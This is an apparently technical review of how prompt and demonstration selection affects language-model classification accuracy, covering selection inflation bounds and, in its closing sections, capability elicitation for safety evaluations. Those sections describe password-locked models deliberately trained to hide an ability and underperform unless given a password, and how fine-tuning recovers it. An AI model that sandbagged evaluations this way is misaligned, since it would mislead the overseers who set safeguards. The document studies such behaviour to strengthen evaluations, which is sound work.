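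Neither criterion shows whether the model has reversed the labels. A prompt that makes the model call every positive review negative and every negative review positive has the same entropy and mutual information as one that gets them all right. The experiment with flipped film reviews showed that demonstrations can cause this reversal. Even a few labelled examples should be enough to catch it, so they are still worth having.

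Lu and colleagues' second criterion favors orders that leave the model less certain about each text, on the theory that overconfidence is a bad sign, whereas Sorensen and colleagues favor certainty. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared such criteria on 13 datasets with 100 wordings each. Favoring uncertainty did no better on average than choosing a wording at random. Global entropy was among the best criteria on datasets with balanced labels, while mutual information did best on unbalanced ones. No criterion was best on every dataset. Combining several criteria raised F1 from 87.8% to 95.0% of the oracle's. These are shares of the oracle's score, so they aren't comparable with the 90% above.

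The results that do share a scale are these:

| Study | Candidates | Labels used to choose | Models | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, split examples | 24 orders | half of the 4 examples | GPT-2 | 17% |
| Perez and colleagues | about 12 wordings | the 5 demonstrations | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 20–40% |
| Lu and colleagues, global entropy | up to 24 orders | none | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 52% |
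| Li and colleagues | 128 orders | up to 1,000 | 12 open models, 0.5B to 8B | 83% |
| Sorensen and colleagues | 20 wordings | none | GPT-3 175B | 90% |

Much of the difference between the selection methods that use labels comes from how many labels they use. Prompt wordings can differ in quality more than example orders do, and by the noise formula, larger differences are easier to detect. It therefore doesn't follow that selecting by mutual information is better than selecting with 1,000 labels.

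The effect of model size is less clear. Perez and colleagues found that selection became riskier as models grew, while Sorensen and colleagues found that it became more reliable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's confident answers are likely to be correct, which would help selection by confidence but not selection by five labels. Global entropy closed the largest share of the gap, 65%, with a mid-sized GPT-2, and only 29% with the largest GPT-3. But the largest GPT-3 had little left to gain, because its random orders already averaged 80.6%, 3.6 points below the oracle. None of these studies tested a recent frontier model.

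### Retrieving examples from a labelled pool

Similarity retrieval, KATE's approach of giving each test item the pool examples most like it, requires a label for every example it might retrieve. It can therefore require many labels, even though it needs neither the test item's label nor a development set.

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used Mistral-7B to detect advertising for illegal goods and services. With 200 demonstrations per prompt, the model reached an F1 of 0.943, close to the 0.948 it reached after fine-tuning for one epoch on 4,480 examples. They conclude that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples. However, their method retrieves demonstrations separately for each item from the training set, so it appears to need all 4,480 labels too, which their figure doesn't count. Their comparison of retrieval with random selection is more informative. With two classes,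 retrieval helped most at eight or fewer demonstrations, and its advantage shrank from 32 on. With 13 classes, it kept a clear lead throughout.

The benefit also depends on the task. Shu and Du (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, tested Llama 3-8B on three two-label datasets. With four examples in the prompt, retrieval by similarity beat random selection by 5 points on film reviews and on matching paraphrases, and by 26 points on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Random selection scored 51.8% on that last task, about the same as guessing, so retrieval may have fixed a prompt that wasn't working. Shu and Du also conclude that some selection algorithms fail to beat random selection. One algorithm they give as an example scored 34% to 36% on the same task, well below chance, which looks more like a problem with reading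 the model's answers than with choosing the examples.

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026 on five text classification datasets. Their own method, DiSP, tries to predict whether a demonstration set will work for an item before running the main model. To train it, they run the main model on each labelled training item with 20 random demonstration sets and record which ones succeed. One small model learns to estimate an item's difficulty from its text, and others learn to predict whether a given set will succeed on it. At test time, DiSP draws random sets until it predicts that one will succeed, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30 depending on the estimated difficulty. The main model then answers once, using that set. If DiSP predicts that every set will fail, or estimates that the item is too hard to justify a search, it uses a random set.

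The table gives average accuracy in percent. UPRISE, Se² and SeDPO are earlier methods that train a model to select examples.

| Method | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random set | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| UPRISE | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

For both models, most of the improvement over zero-shot comes from adding any demonstrations at all. A random set adds 7 to 8 points, and DiSP adds another 4 to 5. Simple word matching did better on average than all three earlier trained methods, two of which did worse than random selection on Llama. But word matching doesn't beat random selection on every task. On Llama, it scored 5.7 points higher on five-grade film reviews but 1.3 points lower on MNLI.

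Some of these differences are too small to trust. The reported percentages are consistent with test samples of about 150 items per dataset, or 750 in total. If two methods disagree on 15% of items, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference on a single dataset has one of more than 3 points. DiSP's lead over retrieval, 2.8 points on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen, is probably real because it appears on both models, but the order of the methods in between could easily change with new test items.

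DiSP also trains quickly, averaging 6.7 minutes per dataset, compared with 157 minutes for SeDPO. But it doesn't suit users with few labels, because it needs labels for its training items and for the examples in its pool, plus a validation set for tuning the judges' thresholds. Wang and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels.

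## How far the score of a chosen prompt is inflated

The prompt that scores highest in a search usually has a lower accuracy on new items than on the items used to choose it. Selection optimism is the difference between the two. It arises even though the model isn't trained on the items used for selection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that picking the highest score favors prompts that were lucky with that particular sample.

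### The best of M equally good prompts

Suppose $M$ prompts have the same true accuracy, and an evaluator scores them all on the same $k$ labelled items. (In this section $k$ counts scored items, not demonstrations.) Each item adds 1 or 0 to a prompt's total. The standard deviation of one such result, $\sigma$, is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the prompt is right half the time. The chance that a given prompt's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ is then at most about

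$$e^{-kt^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With $M$ prompts, the chance that at least one of them is this lucky is at most $M$ times as large. The product equals 1 when

$$t = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log M}{k}}$$

and falls quickly for larger $t$. (All logarithms here are natural.) The winner is the luckiest of the equally good prompts, so on average its score is inflated by up to this amount. With 64 prompts, 64 items and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is 0.180, or 18 points. All 64 prompts could be guessing between two labels, and the evaluator might still report an accuracy of nearly 68%.

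The table gives the limit in points for other searches, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Prompts compared | 64 items | 250 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 50,000 | 29.1 | 14.7 | 7.4 |

The limit on inflation depends much more on the number of items than on the number of prompts. Going from 64 prompts to 4,096 raises the limit by only 41%, while using four times as many items halves it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports the same relationship for language model leaderboards, where halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

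### Why the usual inflation is smaller

Real prompts rarely come close to this limit. The next table shows why for 64 prompts and 64 items. Each row adds a realistic assumption, using error rates that Li and Long measured for 64 prompts on Banking77, the dataset of messages to a bank.

| Assumption | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| The limit, with $\sigma = 0.5$ | 18.0 |
| The average for independent bell curves, instead of the limit | 14.6 |
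| A mean error of 19.2%, so that $\sigma = 0.39$ | 11.5 |
| Shared items, with any two prompts disagreeing on 10% of them | 6.5 |
| True accuracies with a standard deviation of 6 points | 2.8 |

Scoring all the prompts on the same items reduces the noise in comparing them, because only items that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. The noise is then $\tau = \sqrt{d/2k}$, as before, where $d$ is the share of items on which two prompts differ in correctness.

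Real differences between prompts reduce the inflation further. If one prompt is much better than the rest, it wins on nearly any sample and doesn't need luck. With $s$ as the standard deviation of the true accuracies and $m$, as before, as the average lead of the best of $M$ draws in standard deviations, the expected inflation is

$$\frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

With 64 prompts, $m$ is about 2.3. The 6-point spread fits the range of error rates that Li and Long measured, but the 10% disagreement is a guess, so the final 2.8 points is a rough estimate. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) simulated the same effect with 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better than the others. As that candidate's lead grew from one to four standard errors, the bias in the winner's score shrank.

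Pooling items from different benchmarks can overstate how closely the candidates' errors agree. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives an example from a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. For one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 over all the pooled items but 0.46 for the average that the leaderboard reports. The noise that inflates the chosen candidate's score is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the correlation, so the lower figure implies more than twice as much inflation.

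The formula also applies to Li and colleagues' search over example orders. Their task-level oracle scored 5.6 points higher than the average order. If any two orders disagree on 10% to 20% of items, about 1.2 to 2.4 points of that gap are inflation. The oracle scored only 1.0 point higher than the order chosen on development items, so the chosen order may really have been just as good.

### Charging for information

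The number of prompts is a crude measure of how much a search can overfit. Russo and Zou instead measure how much information the choice contains about the data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews this approach. Li and Long apply it to prompts and also cover evaluators who choose which items count toward the score.

They start from the transcript $T$, a record of everything the search chose, including the winning prompt and the items that make up its score. They then compare two pairings of $T$ with data. The real pairing uses the scoring data $S$ that produced $T$, and the other, which they call the ghost law, uses an independent copy of the data. The copy played no part in choosing the winning prompt, so the prompt's score on it is correct on average, with noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$.

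Inflation can therefore come only from the dependence between $T$ and $S$. Li and Long measure this with mutual information, $I(T;S)$, which is zero if the data had no influence on the choice. Let $G$ be the winner's score minus its true accuracy. A standard inequality relates the average of $G$ in the real pairing to its behavior in the ghost pairing, for any positive $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[G] \;\le\; I(T;S) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ghost}}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big] \;\le\; I(T;S) + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2k}$$

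Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the value that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the main result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[G] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;S)}{k}}$$

The choice among $M$ prompts fixed in advance can contain at most $\log M$ nats of information about the data. Replacing $I(T;S)$ with $\log M$ gives the earlier limit for equally good prompts. If the same prompt scores highest on almost every sample, the choice contains almost no information about the data, and the limit is close to zero.

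This result limits the average inflation over many searches. To limit the inflation in a single search with 95% confidence, an evaluator adds $\log 20$ to $\log M$, which raises the correction for 64 prompts and 64 items from 18.0 to 23.6 points. Li and Long also prove that no general correction can shrink at a faster rate. In their simulations with equally good prompts and independent errors, the chosen prompt's average inflation was 48% to 86% of the limit.

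When a search has several rounds, the penalties for the rounds add up. Each of the 64 prompts in Li and Long's experiment combines one of four instructions, one of four retrieval rules and one of four layouts. Choosing these parts one after another gives a penalty of $\log 4 + \log 4 + \log 4 = \log 64$, or 4.16 nats, the same as choosing among all 64 at once. The step-by-step search scores at most 12 of the combinations, but the penalty depends on how many prompts the data could have led it to select, which is still 64.

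The difference is large for the greedy search that Zhang and colleagues used with GPT-2. It scored 394 prompts, and $\log 394$ is 6.0 nats. But earlier scores determined which prompts it tried next, so the correct charge is

$$\log 100 + \log 99 + \log 98 + \log 97 = 18.4 \text{ nats}$$

which is the logarithm of all 94 million ordered sets. With 100 development items, this raises the limit on average inflation from 17 to 30 points. (The test accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported don't need this correction.)

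Narrowing a menu of prompts to a shortlist also requires a correction if the evaluator uses the scoring data to do it. In an extreme simulation, Li and Long shortlisted only the winner of 1,024 prompts and then made no correction for selection because the shortlist held one prompt. The supposed 95% guarantee held in one trial out of 4,000. When they corrected for making the shortlist, it held at least 99% of the time.

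In some searches, a language model writes new candidate prompts as the search proceeds, so there is no fixed list of candidates. For these searches, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) allows for more inflation when a language model assigns the winning prompt a lower probability, given a starting prompt. The allowance is therefore smaller for an ordinary instruction than for a strange one of the same length.

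Steps that don't use the scoring data, including changes of format, don't inflate the score. The global entropy method of Lu and colleagues doesn't inflate it either, because it compares example orders on texts the model generated. Evaluators also avoid inflation by holding back some labels and scoring the chosen prompt on those.

### 64 recipes on Banking77

Li and Long tested these predictions on Banking77, where the model chooses among 77 labels. They call each of their 64 prompts a recipe because it retrieves different demonstrations for each message, taking four or eight from a bank of 2,000 labelled messages. They ran every recipe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, using 256 messages to choose between recipes. They estimated true error on 1,024 other messages for Qwen and 512 for GPT-4.1-mini.

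Each trial drew some of the recipes and some of the 256 messages at random, kept the recipe with the lowest error on those messages, and compared that error with its error on the separate messages. Each of the 30 combinations of menu size (2 to 64 recipes) and sample size (16 to 256 messages) had 400 trials on each of the two models, for a total of 24,000. The inflation figures in the table are for 64 recipes and 64 messages.

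| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inflation (points) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| 95th percentile of inflation (points) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Error of the 64 recipes | 9.2–36.6% | 10.4–27.7% | |
| Zero-shot error | 37.3% | 28.2% | |

Across the 30 combinations, mean inflation rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M/k}$, as the theory predicts. The slope was 0.14 for both models, compared with 0.71 for the limit, so the theory overstates the inflation about fivefold.

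None of the 24,000 trials exceeded its 95% limit. This is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests, because they all resample the same 64 recipes and 256 messages. The lack of failures is also a sign that the limit is too cautious for recipes like these.

The inflation was small compared with the real gains. On both models, even the worst recipe had a slightly lower error than the average zero-shot prompt. The best recipe cut Qwen's error by 28 points, and a recipe picked at random would have cut it by 18 points on average. An ordinary user couldn't reproduce these gains, though, because every recipe needs the bank of 2,000 labelled messages.

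An evaluator can also estimate inflation from the scores themselves instead of relying on the limit. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, resample the test items 4,000 times, using the same resampled items for every prompt to account for the items the prompts share. In each resample, they subtract each prompt's observed gain over the starting prompt, so that no prompt is better than the starting prompt on average, and record the largest gain that remains. The average of these largest gains estimates how much the best prompt would gain by luck.

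They used it to check prompts for Gemma 3 12B, most of them written by automatic optimizers. On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-scoring of eight identity groups by 1.9 points, while luck alone would have given 2.7. The best gain in accuracy over all 3,584 test comments was 0.7 points, and luck would have given 0.8, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.2. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group by 3.8 points. Luck would have given 1.4, so at least part of that gain was probably real.

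### Repeated rewriting with few labels

Inflation can be much larger than on Li and Long's menu when a search repeatedly revises its best prompt so far. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for question types (TREC), Banking77 and school mathematics. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other items.

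The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high when the reused set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. Li and Long's slope of 0.14 would predict only about 7 points for a menu of 64 recipes and 16 items. The loops compared up to 80 rewrites, not many more than 64, so the number of candidates can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that each rewrite starts from an earlier winner and may share some of its luck on the reused items.

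The quality of the rewrites also matters. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. A rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error of the comparison still looks better 16% of the time, and when it does, the comparison overstates its effect by 1.5 standard errors on average. If most rewrites are worse than the current instruction, many of those that replace it will have scored higher by luck.

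Li and Long's accounting can't give a useful guarantee for a loop like this. Each round has five possible outcomes, because the loop can pick one of four rewrites or keep the current instruction. Twenty rounds therefore yield at most $20\log 5$, or 32.2 nats, of information. The resulting limit on average inflation is 100 points with 16 items, which is already the largest inflation possible, and 25 points with 256 items.

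Inflation is easier to see when the starting instruction is already good, because there is less room for real improvement. For each setting, Hu and Tang ran four loops in which a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, tried to improve an instruction that already worked well.

| Task | Items used to choose | Apparent gain (points) | Gain on other items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
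| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

They found similar inflation in the validation scores of GEPA, a prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions after examining its failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's apparent gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but its real gain was 1.2. On TREC the figures were 38.8 and 19.2, so a search can find a better prompt even when its score is badly inflated.

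With other optimizers, the gain shrinks moderately or almost disappears on test items. The 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, *SPLICE* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points on the items used for the search and 0.1 on the test items. Of that 5.8-point difference, 3.6 points are inflation of the chosen prompt's score. The other 2.2 points arise because the starting prompt happened to score that much lower on the search items than on the test items.

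*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study, is harder to interpret. For eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the winning prompt scored 1 to 3 points above a reference value, averaged over each combination of subject and search method. But that reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the winner's accuracy on new questions, and a prompt with a 10-point lead gets only 11% more weight. The 1 to 3 points therefore include real differences between the winner and the other prompts.

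### Choosing at random among good prompts

If several prompts are nearly tied, insisting on a single winner makes the choice depend heavily on luck. Li and Long's alternative, SCAR, picks prompts at random but favors those with low error. The probability of picking prompt $j$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda \hat{L}_j}$$

where $\hat L_j$ is its measured error and $\lambda$ controls how strongly SCAR favors the best scores. For 64 recipes and 64 messages, Li and Long's formula sets $\lambda$ at about 60. One extra mistake in 64 then cuts a recipe's probability by about 61%, so close rivals keep a fair chance and poor recipes almost never come up.

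SCAR's penalty depends only on how far these probabilities differ from an equal chance for every recipe. On Banking77 with 64 messages, the penalty averaged 1.34 nats for Qwen and 1.23 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 4.16 for selecting a single recipe. The table shows the highest true error consistent with the scores at 95% confidence, averaged over 50 samples of messages.

| Model and method | 16 messages | 64 messages | 256 messages |
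|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCAR | 45.5% | 29.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single winner | 53.2% | 32.4% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SCAR | 45.5% | 29.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, single winner | 54.2% | 32.6% | 21.6% |

SCAR gives a better guarantee, but its actual error stayed within one point of the single winner's. The better guarantee can still determine whether an evaluator can show that demonstrations help. With 64 messages, SCAR's guarantee for GPT-4.1-mini beat the zero-shot error in 40.9% of samples, compared with 5.4% for the single winner's. With 128 messages, the figures were 99.2% and 89.2%.

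SCAR's guarantee applies to the average over its random picks, which it makes anew for every message. It doesn't give the accuracy of any one prompt, so it can't replace testing the prompt that an evaluator reports as the task-level oracle.

### Choosing the scored items as well

The corrections so far assume that every prompt is scored on the same items and that all of them count. Li and Long show what can happen if an evaluator also chooses which items to count. Suppose a prompt is right half the time on 256 items. It will get about 128 right, and the evaluator can pick 64 of those and report 100% accuracy. The chance of having fewer than 64 correct answers to pick from is less than one in eight million.

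No correction based only on the number of items and the confidence level can fix such a score. If the evaluator picks $k$ items from $n$, a correction that always works must be at least $1 - 2k/n$, which is 98 points for 64 items out of 6,400. Choosing 64 items from 256 can take 141 nats of information, about 34 times as much as choosing among 64 prompts.

Evaluators are unlikely to do this openly, but cleaning a test set can have a similar but milder effect. If they drop or relabel only the items that a prompt gets wrong, they leave in place any wrong labels that match its answers. Rereading the items that no prompt solves is still worthwhile, as long as evaluators also reread a sample of the solved ones.

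The same accounting explains why more test items don't fix the per-item oracle. With $K$ candidate sets, the oracle makes a separate choice for each of $k$ items, which can cost up to $k\log K$ nats. The number of items cancels out, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit on inflation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2}}$$

With only two candidate prompts, the bound on inflation is already 59 points. A pair of prompts, one that always answers Positive and one that always answers Negative, comes close to this bound, with an inflation of 50 points on balanced data.

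The items used to score a prompt can also end up inside it. Li and Long tested this with GPT-5.2 on a tiny task with invented labels, using eight items to choose between prompts and eight others to check the result. As they copied more of the first eight into the demonstrations, accuracy on those items rose to 100% while accuracy on the others fell to zero.

### What the theory leaves open

The guarantees hold only if every prompt tried is counted. If an evaluator tries ten versions of a 64-prompt menu but reports only the last, the prompt was really chosen from 640, and with 64 scored items the limit on average inflation rises from 18.0 to 22.5 points. Readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other versions. The model must also stay the same, and new items must come from the same source as the scored ones. A prompt chosen on messages to one bank may do worse on messages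 to another for reasons unrelated to selection.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theory covers only the prompts the search could have chosen. Suppose the best of 64 random demonstration sets has an error of 10% on 64 items. With 95% confidence, its true error is below 33.6%, so the model can classify at least 66.4% of new items correctly. As with any tested prompt, this is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If one possible set in a hundred were far better than the rest, 64 random draws would miss all such sets 53% of the time, and correcting for selection optimism would not reveal them.

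## What the range says about a model's capability

Suppose that, for one model on one task, random demonstration sets average 68% and the best set from a search scores 81% on new test items. Both figures are correct. A user with few labels can expect roughly 68%, while someone with more labels and effort could get 81% from the same model.

### Two reasons to measure accuracy

Perez and colleagues argue for the low end of the range because labels used to choose a prompt also count as the user's data. If a researcher uses 500 extra labels to pick the best of a thousand prompts and calls the result learning from five examples, the learner had 505. Knowing that a good prompt exists doesn't help a user find it. On this view, 68% is the figure to report.

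This argument is weaker for common tasks, because prompts can be shared. Once someone has found and published the 81% set, every user of that model can paste it in. For a task such as sorting film reviews, the high end may therefore predict users' accuracy better than random draws do. A bank with a private list of categories can't rely on this, because nobody else will have done the search.

Safety evaluators worry first about underestimating a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that this could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. A developer who believes a model can't do something dangerous may release it without safeguards. People who want to misuse it can then spend months improving prompts with their own labeled data, and average performance over random prompts is a poor guide to what they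 will achieve.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such tests. The company defines the level of capability at which misuse could occur and maps it to a score on a set of tasks. If a model lacks the capability, the company can argue that the model needs no mitigations, which the paper calls an "inability" safety case. A score from weak prompts is the wrong evidence for this argument because it can understate what the model can do.

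*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Even a confirmed oracle is only a lower bound on ability, so the upper bound relies on an extra argument that if the evaluation team is more capable than the people it stands in for, those people probably won't get more out of the model than the team did. In the post's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The argument doesn't extend to openly released models, because no team can stand in for everyone who works on them.

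### Elicitation error

The shortfall that worries safety evaluators has a simple definition. Let $\Pi$ be all the prompts, or trained versions of the model, that a stated set of methods and amount of effort could produce. If the evaluator reports the score $\hat A$, the elicitation error is

$$E(\Pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} A(\pi) - \hat A$$

The evaluator has to state $\Pi$, because allowing more methods or effort can only raise the maximum. Nobody can calculate $E$ for an ordinary model, since the maximum is unknown, but it helps to split it in two. With $\hat\pi$ as the prompt behind the reported score,

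$$E(\Pi) = \Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} A(\pi) - A(\hat\pi)\Big] - \Big[\hat A - A(\hat\pi)\Big]$$

The left bracket is how far the chosen prompt falls short of the best one, and the right bracket is how much the chosen prompt's score is inflated. These errors can cancel: if the best prompt is 5 points better than the chosen one, and the chosen one's score is 5 points too high, the reported score matches the best prompt's true score by accident. Testing the chosen prompt on new items removes the inflation on average, but it doesn't reduce the shortfall, however many items are used.

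Claims of ability and inability therefore need different evidence. One confirmed prompt is enough to show that the model can reach 75%. Showing that it can't requires every prompt in $\Pi$ to fall short, and a failed search has checked only some of them. If 299 example sets drawn at random from a pool all score below 75%, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the possible sets from that pool reach it. With four demonstrations from a pool of 100, up to about 940,000 ordered sets could still reach 75%. The result also doesn't apply to other pools or instructions.

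Greenblatt and colleagues also distinguish having a capability from showing it, but they limit which prompts count. In their terms, a model *possesses* a capability if it *exhibits* it with some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask a model to translate single words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

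For classification, eight fixed demonstrations that make the categories clear would count as "reasonable". An oracle that chooses demonstrations for each test item to push the model toward the true label is excluded, because the evaluator is then supplying the answer. Retrieving demonstrations from thousands of labelled texts is a borderline case, since a near-copy of the test item can reveal the answer.

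### A threshold between the two ends

The model in the earlier example has a random average of 68% and an oracle accuracy of 81%. If a safety team had decided in advance that a model needs extra safeguards once it can classify certain sensitive messages with 75% accuracy, whether this model needs them would depend on which figure the team used, because the threshold falls between the two.

If the 81% comes from 405 correct answers on 500 new messages, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 5.5 points. The model can then do at least 75.5% with 95% confidence, and the team should treat the threshold as crossed. The low random average doesn't weaken this conclusion. With the same score on 400 messages, the guarantee would be 74.9%, and the team would need either more messages or a less cautious calculation. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 78.1% for 500 messages.)

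The random draws still matter because they show how easily someone could cross the threshold by accident. If the scores of random sets follow a bell curve with an average of 68%, about one set in twelve reaches 75% when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about one in 850 does when it is 2.3 points.

Now suppose that the confirmed oracle had scored 73%, leaving both ends of the range below the threshold. People with the evaluator's methods and effort, or less, would probably fall short of the threshold too. But the result would not establish that the model is safe, because an elicitation error of only 2 points would be enough to overturn that conclusion.

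If the search used 600 labelled messages, an adversary with the same 600 could train the model on them, provided the adversary has the model's weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. A team worried about this adversary should also measure fine-tuned accuracy.

### What fine-tuning adds

The gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the number and quality of the labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this on Llama-3 8B with yes-or-no versions of three question datasets. In an imaginary currency, they priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The weak labels came from a much smaller model that they had trained on the task. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, for each labeling budget.

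| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt | – | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |

At $5, prompting was the only option, and a bigger budget never improved it. Fine-tuning was 29 points ahead at the largest budget. But Mallen and Belrose shuffled the demonstrations for every item and used "0" and "1" as the label words, which carry no information about the task. Prompting's 58% therefore belongs at the low end of its range, and searching for better examples and using meaningful label words might have closed part of the gap with fine-tuning.

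Spending everything on weak labels worked best up to a budget of about $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024 upward. An adversary without expert labels could therefore still make substantial progress with many cheap, partly wrong ones. Label quality mattered a great deal in the training data but hardly at all in the prompt, which fits the earlier results with randomly labelled demonstrations.

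Larger models also needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correctly labeled examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, reached 92% after training on ten examples. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service or the model's earlier training may explain part of that result.

### When training reveals an ability and when it teaches one

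A large gain from fine-tuning could mean that training brought out an ability the model already had or that it created a new one. An adversary who can do the same training gets the ability either way, but the difference matters to anyone judging what prompts alone could achieve, because no prompt can reveal an ability the model doesn't yet have.

The amount of training data helps show whether a model learned a task from the examples or could already do it. Ten yes-or-no labels contain at most ten bits of information, far too little to teach the material for an exam that covers dozens of subjects, so GPT-4o-mini must already have been able to answer most of the questions. A model could learn a good deal from four thousand labelled examples, and Llama-3 8B was still improving at that point, so its 87% could reflect both existing ability and what it learned from the examples.

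Shrivastava and colleagues provide a better test, because some of their training runs used labels the model produced itself. The model first labels some examples without seeing any demonstrations. Its answers become the labels in its next prompts, and the cycle repeats. Between rounds, a program removes contradictions, for instance by rejecting one of two solutions that give different answers to the same math problem. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

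With about 2,000 training items, this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from abilities that the model already had, since its own labels contain almost no outside information. (One dataset, TruthfulQA, is an exception, because the program used the true labels to decide which answers contradicted each other.)

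Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set to about 30,000 items on the two datasets that had enough data. Training on correct labels then added roughly another 10 points. The self-labelling methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some runs collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that larger training runs likely teach the model something new. That is the most natural reading, but the collapses show that self-labelling can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge, so some of the extra 10 points may not be new learning.

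### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

An evaluator can measure elicitation error directly if the model's best score is known. Some researchers therefore build models with a deliberately hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

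Their multiple-choice model is the most relevant one here. It was a version of Mistral-7B trained on prompts that each contained one correctly answered question, and it learned to give poor answers without the password even after a correct demonstration. A search over correctly labelled demonstrations therefore starts at a disadvantage with such a model.

Fine-tuning did recover the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of it, but the multiple-choice model needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each multiple-choice label contains so little information. The answer to a four-option question contains at most two bits, while a written solution shows the model a whole method.

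Training on 512 problems from one area usually restored performance in other areas too, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each area with its own password. Such transfer also helps show whether training revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. If training on biology questions raises a model's score in law, the training is very unlikely to have taught it law.

The quality of the training examples limited how much accuracy fine-tuning could recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, which were often wrong, accuracy stayed below the known best no matter how many examples they used.

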